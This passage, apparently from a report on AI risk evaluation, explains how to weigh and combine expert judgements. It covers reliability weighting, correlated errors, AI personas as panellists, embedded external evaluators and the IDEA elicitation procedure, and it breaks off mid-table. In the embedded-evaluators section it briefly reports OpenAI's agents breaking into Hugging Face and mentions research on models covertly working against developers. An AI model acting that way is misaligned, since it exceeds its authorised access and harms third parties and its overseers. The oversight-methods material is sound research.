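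Some philosophers doubt that anyone can use the idea of peerhood outside invented examples. According to Betts, Nathan King argued in 2012 that real people almost never meet the conditions. Betts adds that even if two people did meet them, neither should feel sure of having found a peer, because cognitive biases distort how people rate their own and others' abilities. Justin thinks the idea does apply to real disagreements, and cites another philosopher's point that idealised cases are a starting point for messier ones. A team can avoid much of this dispute because it needs only a rough idea of how much more reliable one person is than another on the part in question.

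### How much weight the better judge should get

Suppose two evaluators estimate the same quantity. Neither tends to err in one direction, and their errors are independent of each other. The variance of a person's errors is the average of the squared errors, so a less reliable judge has a higher variance. If the first person has variance v₁ and receives weight w, and the second has variance v₂ and receives the rest, the variance of the combined estimate is:

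w² × v₁ + (1 − w)² × v₂

The variance of the team's weighted average is lowest when each person's weight is proportional to one divided by their variance. For two people with variances of 1 and 4, those values are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8. This is lower than the better judge's variance of 1, so including a much less reliable second person still improves the team's estimate.

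The team loses that gain if it weights the two judges equally. Equal weights give a variance of (v₁ + v₂)/4, which is 1.25 here and worse than the better judge alone. Equal weighting beats the better judge only if the other person's variance is less than three times as large, which means typical errors less than about 1.7 times as large. If the specialist is usually within 10 percentage points of the truth and a colleague is usually within 20, the team would do better to use the specialist's estimate alone than to average the two.

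| Method, for variances of 1 and 4 | Variance of the result |
|---|---|
| Better judge alone | 1 |
| Equal weights | 1.25 |
| 0.8 to the better judge, 0.2 to the other | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to the worse judge by mistake, 0.2 to the other | 2.6 |

The last row shows the risk of unequal weights. If the team correctly identifies the better judge, the variance falls from 1.25 to 0.8, but if it picks wrongly, the variance more than doubles. On average, unequal weights beat equal ones only if the team picks correctly more than 75% of the time. This threshold holds for any two unequal variances when the team uses the weights that would be best if its pick were correct. A less confident team can use weights closer to equal. At 75% confidence, weights of 0.65 and 0.35 give an expected variance of 1.14, slightly better than equal weights.

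All of this assumes unbiased and independent errors. Averaging helps less when people tend to make the same mistakes, and it can't remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction.

### Whether status shows who is better

A team that doesn't know its members' error variances may judge them by reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested how well that works, using responses from 123 experts in fields such as medicine, biosecurity and ecology. They held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, with 13 to 25 people in each. Participants briefly described their training and experience, then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do on test questions about the workshop's subject. The researchers measured each person's status by the average rating the others gave them.

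Everyone then answered five to ten factual questions whose answers the researchers knew from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. They first answered alone, then saw one another's estimates and in most cases discussed them, and finally answered again in private.

The experts largely agreed about each other's expertise. Their ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with the ratings they received, even though some participants had only heard each person introduce themselves for about a minute. More experienced people had higher status in every workshop, but status barely predicted accuracy. Its correlation with people's errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 in the first round and from −0.47 to 0.12 in the second. A negative correlation means that people with higher status made smaller errors. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

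That doesn't make status worthless, because the workshops were too small to detect a modest relationship. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 in size to count as significant, and the one workshop with 20 people just missed that in its second round. Averaged across the workshops, with larger ones counting for more, the correlation is about −0.18 in both rounds. If status and accuracy both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the higher-ranked of two people would be the more accurate about 56% of the time. That is better than a coin toss, but it is well below the 75% that a team would need before giving the higher-ranked person the larger weight. (The average and the 56% are calculations from the published correlations.)

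Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average answer was about as accurate as the highest-ranked person's, or more accurate, in all but one workshop, where that person did slightly better. The comparison favours the group, though, because it uses the group's answers from after discussion but the individual's from before, and discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops.

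*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a later study of experts on the Great Barrier Reef, had similar results. It compared the first answers of 76 participants and found no clear differences in performance by age, title, type of employer or previous work as an adviser on the reef. There was some evidence that the 54 people who had published at least one technical report or paper were better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. So a team may learn a little from whether someone has done technical work in the area, but probably not much from their title.

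### What pairs learn from working together

Burgman's experts had little time to get to know one another's abilities. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied pairs who made many decisions together on a task with a correct answer. Each person saw two displays of six striped patches, each for 85 milliseconds, and had to say which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If the two disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer.

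| Experiment | Pairs | Conditions | Joint decisions compared with the better member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Similar ability; pairs talked and learned the correct answer | Better |
| 2 | 11 | Researchers secretly made the task harder for one member on some trials | No reliable improvement on those trials |
| 3 | 14 | Pairs saw each other's choices and the correct answer but couldn't talk | No improvement |
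| 4 | 11 | Pairs talked but never learned the correct answer | Better |

In the second experiment, when one person's sensitivity was less than about 40% of the other's, most pairs did worse than the better member would have done alone. The fourth experiment is the most encouraging for AI evaluators, who rarely learn the correct answer, because its pairs improved just by talking.

The results fit a model in which people tell each other how confident they are on each trial. A person's sensitivity is inversely proportional to their typical error. If the two sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the model predicts a joint sensitivity of (s₁ + s₂)/√2. This exceeds the better member's sensitivity only if the other person has at least about 41% of it or, equivalently, if their variance is no more than about 5.8 times the better member's. Plain averaging stops helping at three times. With variances of 1 and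 4, sharing confidence would make the pair as good as one judge with a variance of 0.89, compared with 1.25 for equal weights and 0.8 for ideal weights.

Expressing confidence helps because a less reliable person who knows their own limits will usually express less of it, and so will have less influence without anyone having to rank the two people. It falls short of the ideal because, as *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains, people seem to communicate the strength of what they saw relative to their own unreliability, and the listener can't separate the two. Evaluators could separate them by stating what the evidence seems to show and, separately, how often they have misread such evidence.

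The pairs in the experiments had an easier problem than an evaluation team does. Someone who looks at a faint patch has some direct sense of how clearly they saw it, while someone estimating what criminals would do with a model has no such signal. The experiments show that people can share well-founded confidence, but a team can't assume that its members' confidence is well founded.

Even people who can see that they differ in ability may not act on it. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, ran a similar task with pairs in Denmark, Iran and China. The task had 256 trials and all the participants were men, according to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why We Give Too Much Weight*. When two partners disagreed, one of them saw the other's answer and made the final decision. Less accurate members gave their partners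 less weight than the partners' accuracy justified, and more accurate members gave theirs more, so both behaved as though they were about equally good. They still did this when the researchers told them about the gap in ability and when they were paid for accuracy.

The review article *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may do this to avoid conflict or share responsibility for a difficult decision. It also reports that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence. That habit would weaken the process that helped Bahrami's pairs, because the less reliable person would no longer sound less sure.

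### How people treat advice

Studies of advice show a different error. In a typical experiment, people estimate a fact such as the number of calories in an orange, see someone else's estimate and give a final answer. Researchers calculate the weight each person gave the advice from how far their answer moved towards it. Someone who starts at 10, receives advice of 30 and finishes at 14 has moved a fifth of the way, a weight of 0.2.

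Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion, a tendency they called egocentric discounting. *Seeking advice*, a later paper, describes this as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, found that advice made answers more accurate, but by less than it could have, and that it had less influence the further it was from the person's first opinion. Discounting advice because it is far from one's own opinion is close to judging a peer to be less expert because they disagree. An evaluator who does this may listen least to the colleague whose estimate would change theirs the most.

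Yaniv et al. (2012) report that people gave others' opinions about the same total weight whether they received two, four or eight of them. One explanation they describe for discounting others' opinions in general is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind anyone else's. If that is right, evaluators who exchange reasons along with their numbers should discount each other's judgements less.

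Researchers can't always say how much weight people should have given to advice. *Context of advice* points out that in many experiments the advisers are more accurate on average than the people they advise, so even equal weight is too little. In other experiments, equal weight may be right.

The more accurate members of Mahmoodi's pairs gave their partners' opinions too much weight, while people in advice studies usually give others' opinions too little. One possible reason is that the pairs shared responsibility for a decision, whereas a person who receives advice is usually solely responsible. If so, people in an internal review meeting are more likely to treat unequally expert colleagues as equals, and a developer who receives a written report from an outside reviewer is more likely to discount it. Neither prediction has been tested directly among AI evaluators.

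### A panel with no answer key

Unlike the researchers in these studies, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had no known answers against which to score their experts. Their December report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, followed up the Cybench workshop with a more detailed exercise. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The experts considered a criminal group that breaks into a small company through its public-facing software, encrypts its data and demands money.

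The researchers divided this scenario into ten parts, including the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance of success at various steps and the damage from a successful attack. Experts estimated how these would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of five levels of difficulty. To save time, the researchers left out probabilities that were already at least 85% without AI. For each estimate, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They followed the same IDEA procedure as the workshop, with experienced forecasters leading the discussion online.

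The researchers wanted to know whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation, across the estimates, between the distance of the best guess from the group's average and the width of the range between the lowest and highest plausible values. A high correlation means that the expert tended to give wider ranges when further from the others. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The researchers took this to suggest that some experts adjusted their uncertainty appropriately, while others may have been consistently too confident or not confident enough.

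They cautioned that the figure doesn't measure accuracy, since every expert might be far from the truth. Suppose the group's average for some probability is 30% and the true value is 60%. An expert who answers 60%, with a range from 55% to 65%, is right and justifiably confident, but this answer counts against them because its range is narrow and far from the group's average. An expert who answers 31% with an equally narrow range looks sensible despite being wrong.

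The correlation also depends only on which ranges are wider than others, so an expert could make every range a tenth of its proper width and get the same correlation. The raw widths may not be comparable, since experts chose their own confidence levels. A range that someone thinks has a 60% chance of containing the truth should be narrower than one with a 90% chance, but the calculation, as the report describes it, only subtracts the lowest value from the highest. If the researchers also combined probabilities with quantities such as dollars of damage without rescaling them, the large quantities would have both wide ranges and large distances, raising the correlation whether or not the expert was responding to disagreement.

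The measure also rests on a philosophical assumption. Murray and colleagues treat the experts as equally informed peers and, like supporters of conciliation, think it rational for an expert who is far from the group to be more uncertain. But if one of the nine knew far more about ransomware than the others, that person would have good reason to keep a narrow range while disagreeing with all of them. An expert with a correlation of 0.08 could therefore be either the most careless member of the panel or the best informed.

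Two experts' individual answers were more revealing. One estimate was a third of the baseline without AI, which suggests that the expert had overlooked the baseline. The other expert gave the same figure for every benchmark task, however difficult. That could be carelessness or a considered view that these puzzles are uninformative about real attacks, a view Group B leaned towards in the Cybench workshop. A facilitator could find out which by asking the expert one question.

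### What a team can check

A record of past predictions is the most direct evidence of expertise, but evaluators rarely have one for the harms that matter most. Burgman and colleagues note that weather forecasters learn quickly because they soon find out whether they were right, and that experts may do badly where feedback is weak. A team can create some feedback by asking evaluators to predict results it will soon have, such as the next model's score on a test or the outcome of an uplift trial that is still running. Someone who predicts these well has shown skill at those steps of the argument, but the team would still be guessing that the skill extends to estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

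Test questions give quicker evidence, and Burgman and colleagues recommend them for choosing experts. They suggest drawing questions from unpublished data, earlier case studies and other locations, and matching them to the judgements the experts will make. For a biology evaluation, the team could show people a troubleshooting task and ask what share of PhD scientists solved it. Only one of the 124 people who attended Burgman's workshops refused to let the researchers use their estimates, so experts may object less than organisers fear. Roger Cooke's method uses the answers to such questions to weight each expert's estimates.

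A short test is enough if the gap in ability is large. With normally distributed errors and questions of equal difficulty, one question would correctly identify the better of two judges with error variances of 1 and 4 about 70% of the time. Two questions would raise that to 80%, and five to 92%. If the variances were 1 and 2, five questions would be right only 77% of the time, barely above the 75% needed to justify the full unequal weights. But weighting two judges equally loses little accuracy when they are that similar.

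Courts also have to judge whether people who claim expertise have it. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined 11 experts in an Australian case and found information about how well they performed their methods for only three. One of the three, a bloodstain analyst, had passed an assessment that included a practical test. After classifying stains on the witness stand, the analyst conceded that some of their earlier classifications in the case were wrong. The courtroom demonstration was a better check than the assessment because it used the same task, and sometimes the same material, as the disputed judgement.

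Hours spent with the model are easy to record, but teams can easily give them too much weight. The biosafety experts on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent panel had only a few hours each, and participants in the Cybench workshop didn't test a model at all. A team should also note which version each person used, whether it refused requests and which tools it had. Someone who spent a day with a version that refused most biology questions may know less about the model's abilities than someone who spent an hour with one that didn't. Time with the model affects what evidence a person has seen, so it helps determine whether two people are peers, but it doesn't show that either interprets the evidence well.

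A job title is too broad to describe what an evaluator is competent to judge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, even expert virologists get most questions in their own specialities wrong. A virologist who has studied one family of viruses for decades may have no experience of growing another. The team can ask evaluators which techniques they have used, whether they have taught beginners to use them, and whether they have tried to get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. It can then ask which parts of the estimate each person would rather leave to someone else, and give that person's figures less weight on those parts.

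## Whether their judgements are independent

Five expert evaluators can be little better than one if they all make the same mistakes. For averaging purposes, judgements are independent when their errors don't tend to occur together. People also call reviewers independent if they don't work for the developer or rely on its money, but a reviewer can have either kind of independence without the other.

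Two groups with no ties to OpenAI might both have read in its April 2025 system card that o3 scored 43% on ProtocolQA, and concluded that the model troubleshoots as well as a typical PhD scientist. When OpenAI later removed contamination, the score fell below the scientists' median, so both groups would have been wrong in the same direction and for the same reason. Two OpenAI employees, however, could work from unrelated evidence. If one interviewed virologists about what stops novices and the other ran an uplift trial, a misleading interview wouldn't distort the trial's result.

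### What makes evaluators wrong together

| What evaluators share | How it ties their errors together | What would loosen the tie |
|---|---|---|
| A test set | A leaked or badly designed question misleads everyone who relies on the score | Some evaluators use results from a different test |
| A summary document | Everyone misses what its author left out or worded badly | Some evaluators read the transcripts instead |
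| Training and assumptions | People from one field overlook the same obstacles, or the same routes to harm | The team adds someone from another field |
| A senior colleague's opinion, heard first | Others move towards it even when it is wrong | Everyone writes down an estimate before anyone speaks |
| An employer | Everyone may feel the same pressure to approve a release | The team adds people whose jobs don't depend on the release |

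There is little direct evidence on how strong each tie is among people who evaluate AI models, but one could have arisen in the Cybench workshop, where the organisers told every expert that criminals succeed 25% of the time without a model. If the true figure had been 10%, all the experts would have started from the same wrong number, and discussion would probably not have revealed the error.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

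The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the best-known argument for majority judgement in 1785. Suppose each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

If five evaluators judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, the probability that all five are right is 32.77% (0.8⁵), that exactly four are right is 40.96% (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2), and that exactly three are right is 20.48% (10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²). The majority is therefore right 94.2% of the time, although the five disagree in 67.2% of cases.

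| Vote | How often it happens | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 32.8% | 99.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 41.6% | 98.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 25.6% | 80% |

Dissent is normal in a very good panel, and one dissenter is the most common result. The margin still matters, because opposing votes cancel out in pairs, which leaves a 3–2 majority no more reliable than a single evaluator.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, studied how often people who consult several advisers see them split, counting a split only when at least two advisers are on each side. This happens 25.6% of the time in the example above. Larger panels split more often. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel splits in about 61% of cases.

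They also found that when each adviser is less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel is at least as likely to split as to have a correct majority. Fourteen advisers who are each 70% accurate are enough, as are six who are each 60% accurate. At 80% or above, this never happens, whatever the panel's size. A team can't use the 80% boundary to decide when to stop adding people, because a split panel can still have a correct majority.

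The theorem applies to human advisers as well as AI ones, but only if each question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and the advisers are independent, equally accurate, and each right more than half the time. Risk ratings fit these assumptions poorly. For example, OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether help is "meaningful", and two careful people could answer differently without either being wrong. The theorem works better for narrower questions, such as whether most novices in a planned trial will complete a protocol.

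Even independent evaluators might each be more likely to be wrong than right about a particular question, perhaps because everyone in the field has underestimated novices. If each of the five has only a 40% chance of being right, their majority has a 32% chance, and adding more people with the same chance lowers it further. Nobody could detect this from the votes, because a panel whose members are right 40% of the time splits as often as one whose members are right 60% of the time.

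### When unanimity is a warning

If the five evaluators are independent and each is 80% accurate, the chance that they all agree on five ratings in a row is about 0.4%. A team with that record has reason to ask whether its members are judging separately. But the questions may also have been easy, since independent evaluators who are each right 98% of the time would all agree on five ratings in a row about 60% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues therefore treat a shortage of disagreements as evidence of dependence only after allowing for easy questions and for differences in accuracy.

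Dependence also makes agreement less informative. Suppose the five evaluators are each right 80% of the time, but in half of all cases they all repeat one person's opinion instead of judging independently. They then agree in 66% of cases, compared with 33% for a fully independent panel. But their unanimous verdicts are right only 85% of the time, barely more often than a single evaluator's, while an independent panel's would be right 99.9% of the time. All five are wrong in 10% of cases, compared with about 1 in 3,000 for an independent panel.

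If a question has a correct answer, disagreement about it proves that someone is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, uses this to build alarms for AI models that grade other models' work. If two graders give different answers to 5 of 20 yes-or-no questions, they have made at least five errors between them, so at least one grader has an accuracy of 85% or less. Working this out doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers. If the graders agree on all 20, their shared score could be anything from 0 to 100%.

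### How many judges a panel is worth

For numerical estimates, a team can calculate how much dependence between evaluators reduces the accuracy of their combined estimate. Suppose n evaluators estimate the same quantity and the team takes a simple average of their answers. Suppose also that their errors all have the same variance, v, and that any two evaluators' errors have the same correlation, r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that everyone makes the same error.

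The variance of the average includes one term for each of the n evaluators and one for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

(n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v) / n² = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of judges, which is the number of independent evaluators who would do as well as the panel:

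m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7 independent ones. As the panel grows, its effective number approaches 1/r.

| Correlation | 2 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 16 evaluators | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 16 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

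Averaging evaluators' estimates reduces only the errors they make separately, which limits how much it can improve accuracy. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed this limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Suppose a flawed test typically pushes everyone's estimate off by 10 percentage points in the same direction, and each evaluator adds a separate error of about 10 points. The variance of each person's error is 100 + 100 = 200, and half of it is shared, so the correlation between evaluators' errors is 0.5. Averaging five estimates cuts the separate variance to 20 but leaves the shared variance at 100, so the typical error falls only from about 14 points to 11.

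The panel will also look more precise than it is. The evaluators' answers differ only because of their separate errors, so the spread does not reflect the error they share. Someone who assumed the five estimates were independent would calculate a typical error of about 4.5 points for the average, when the real figure is 11.

Two evaluators with unrelated errors are more useful than 16 whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. A team with several evaluators who see the same evidence may therefore gain more by changing what one of them looks at than by recruiting another.

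The formula is a rough guide, because real correlations differ from pair to pair. Three virologists might share many errors with each other and few with the team's engineer. To measure the correlation, a team needs questions with known answers, because people can agree closely by being accurate as well as by sharing errors. If evaluators regularly predict the results of tests that are still running, the team can later check whether they tend to miss in the same direction.

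### AI models as extra panel members

AI models make it easy to enlarge a panel. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran panels in which one model played five experts, including a malware analyst, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The personas followed the Delphi procedure, and a model acting as facilitator summarised their answers between rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the approach on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked the personas to estimate it from the other agents' results in a single round. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Guessing the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But across the models tested, the personas' plausible ranges contained the true value in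 only 39% to 80% of cases. Predicting a benchmark score is also much easier than predicting what criminals would do with a model.

For that harder kind of question, the researchers could only compare the models with people. They repeated the Cybench workshop, where the two human groups had differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by only 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8 because it predicted more risk. GPT-5.1's closeness to Group A doesn't show that Group A was right. A team that added the GPT-5.1 panel to the two human groups would mostly give extra weight to Group A's view that solving hard puzzles is a good sign of real hacking ability.

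Several personas of one model seem to add very little independent information. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study that followed the workshop. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. If both figures measure typical differences in the same way, the choice of model accounts for at least three quarters of the variance in the estimates, and by the formula five personas are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges. After the personas had seen the facilitator's summary, the differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points, and the five personas were equivalent to about 1.01 judges.

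This calculation is approximate, and it probably makes the personas look better than they are because it ignores errors that both models share. But it is consistent with another of the researchers' results. When they replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" on the workshop questions, the panel's estimates changed by an average of only 3 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

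Models from different companies can also make the same mistake. According to the information sheet in the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay hand over $550,000. The experts were supposed to start from $550,000, but on each model, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. A facilitator who saw eight out of ten panellists agree might have taken the lower figure seriously, even though the eight had all misread the same ambiguous sheet. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

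Murray and colleagues, who ran the original ransomware study, had themselves compared their nine human experts with five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound because the risk model multiplies the quantities. For example, halving the number of attackers, each attacker's attacks per year and the damage per attack reduces the total to an eighth. In some cases, the human experts predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

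The simulated experts also varied less than the human ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that this could reflect genuine agreement or a lack of diversity among the personas. The comparison with Lorenz and Fritz's results makes a lack of diversity more likely. When estimating the same study's quantities, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted more uplift than the human experts did when the attackers had a very capable model, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had tended to be too low. The two teams used different prompts, so the model may not be the only cause. Five personas that agree can still all be far from the human estimates, and whether they are too high or too low depends on the set-up.

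Asking one model the same question many times has a similar weakness. The answers are independent draws, so a majority vote improves on a single answer if the model is right 70% of the time on that question. If it is right 40% of the time, more draws make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

A team that wants AI panellists would do better to use several models than several personas, and to count each model as at most one judge. Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by the disagreement between models and the spread of first-round answers, because the facilitator's summary narrows the spread of final answers without making the estimates more certain.

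### Who pays, who grants access and who controls publication

Financial and professional ties are dangerous mainly because they can push errors in one direction. If everyone who judges a model would benefit from its release, averaging their opinions won't remove the bias. Even honest evaluators can be misled if the developer chooses which evidence they see. And if the developer controls publication, outsiders may read only the favourable findings, even if the evaluators judged the model well.

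*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes several jobs for outside assessors. In some of these jobs, assessors are more likely to share the developer's errors than in others. An assessor who reruns the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring can catch mistakes in how the developer ran them, but will inherit any flaw in the tests themselves. One who reviews the design can ask, for example, whether hacking puzzles measure real attacking ability, but won't find errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Assessors who choose their own methods, which the Forum calls methodological independence, are the most likely to notice something the developer's approach can't detect.

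The Forum accepts that a company's own staff can do this last job if they are sufficiently separate from the teams that run the regular tests. That makes sense for keeping their errors independent, but the staff still depend on the company for money. The Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and it calls for sustainable funding without explaining who should provide it. Both positions are convenient for its members. An assessor who receives only the minimum can't easily discover that the developer has misjudged what is necessary.

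### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, supports the change in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests just before release couldn't have caught problems that arose earlier in development, including the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

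Anthropic acted on its pledge in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving a METR team employee-like access and is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors. The table compares the terms for two of these teams, based on Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

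| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk evaluators see, except for narrow categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Code, datasets, training results and unfinished versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to treat the team like colleagues | Apollo can speak to employees OpenAI selects, and can suggest others |
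| Publication | Anthropic has no veto. It can require cuts in categories set in advance, and METR can object publicly if it thinks they go too far | Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence that supports them |

Apollo's terms leave OpenAI with more control. OpenAI has agreed not to hide information just because it is unfavourable, but it can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and an outsider may struggle to tell which reason applied. The choice of employees is also a weakness, because six evaluators who hear from the same approved staff could all form the same wrong impression. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a useful protection because readers can at least judge how much support its conclusions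 have.

The other OpenAI projects are also narrow. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised, and judging by Apollo's terms, he is right.

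Formal terms may also have little effect if staff are afraid to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, evaluators would depend more on official documents.

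Funding arrangements vary even within one company. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is nonetheless paying Accenture directly, and that the two already had a joint business group. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but it still has a valuable commercial relationship to protect. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funds. METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, is better placed than most to do that.

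Embedding an evaluator with the developer's team can make the evaluator more accurate, but it can also make their errors more like the team's. Suppose the team has a typical error of 10 points. An outsider with little access has a typical error of 20 points, unrelated to the team's. An embedded evaluator has a typical error of 12 points, but shares enough evidence and assumptions with the team that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With optimal weights, adding the outsider's estimate to the team's cuts the variance from 100 to 80, while adding the embedded evaluator's cuts it only to 87. With equal weights, the embedded evaluator is the better addition, because the variance is 91 with their estimate and 125 with the outsider's.

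The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a developer should keep some reviewers at a distance even after embedding others. Embedded evaluators can also help keep their errors independent by writing down an estimate before reading the company's conclusion, and by running some tests of their own design.

Different companies' reviews may also share errors. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do this work, and METR now has projects inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR underestimates a particular danger, it could do so at both companies, and a second reassuring report would then add little evidence to the first.

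## Running the discussion

Evaluators who talk to each other can share evidence and correct misunderstandings, but they can also pick up each other's mistakes. Nobody can reliably reconstruct each person's initial view afterwards, so a team should collect private estimates before anyone speaks. The IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which the Cybench workshop and the ransomware study both used, works this way. It grew out of Australian government requests for better biosecurity advice. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it.

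### The IDEA procedure step by step

A coordinator prepares the questions, and at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, check them for ambiguity. A facilitator runs the discussion and an analyst handles the numbers. One person can take several of these roles if they have no conflict of interest, which should rule out a manager responsible for the model's release date. The procedure is for questions of fact, so a team can use it to estimate how many novices would succeed with a model's help, but not to decide how many successes are tolerable.

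The panel first meets to go through the questions. Members then don't discuss them with each other until everyone has submitted an estimate, though they can consult anyone else and any source. Suppose the team wants to know how many of 100 novices would complete a laboratory protocol with the model's help. Each evaluator privately gives four answers, in this order:

1. the lowest plausible number
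2. the highest plausible number
3. a best guess
4. their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest numbers

People give the extremes first so that they consider what could make the answer low or high before they become attached to one number. The confidence scale starts at 50% because anyone less sure would be saying that the truth probably lies outside their own range.

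Hemming and colleagues leave out the fourth answer when the question is about the probability of a single event, such as an attack on a particular company this year, because people find it hard to say how confident they are in a probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask for all four answers even for these questions.

The two guides also differ on when to share background information. Hemming and colleagues recommend waiting until after the first estimates, since experts tend to stay close to any figure they see, even an irrelevant one. Murray and colleagues provide base rates, incident reports and similar cases at the start. An evaluation team can't withhold the test results its members are judging, but it could withhold the developer's interpretation of them until everyone has made a first estimate.

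The analyst then puts everyone's range on the same scale. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, U the highest, C the person's stated confidence and S the confidence level the team wants to display, the adjusted limits are:

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

The table applies this to three invented evaluators, using code names and a display level of 80%.

| Evaluator | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | Range shown to the panel |
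|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 5 | 30 | 10 | 50% | 2 to 42 |
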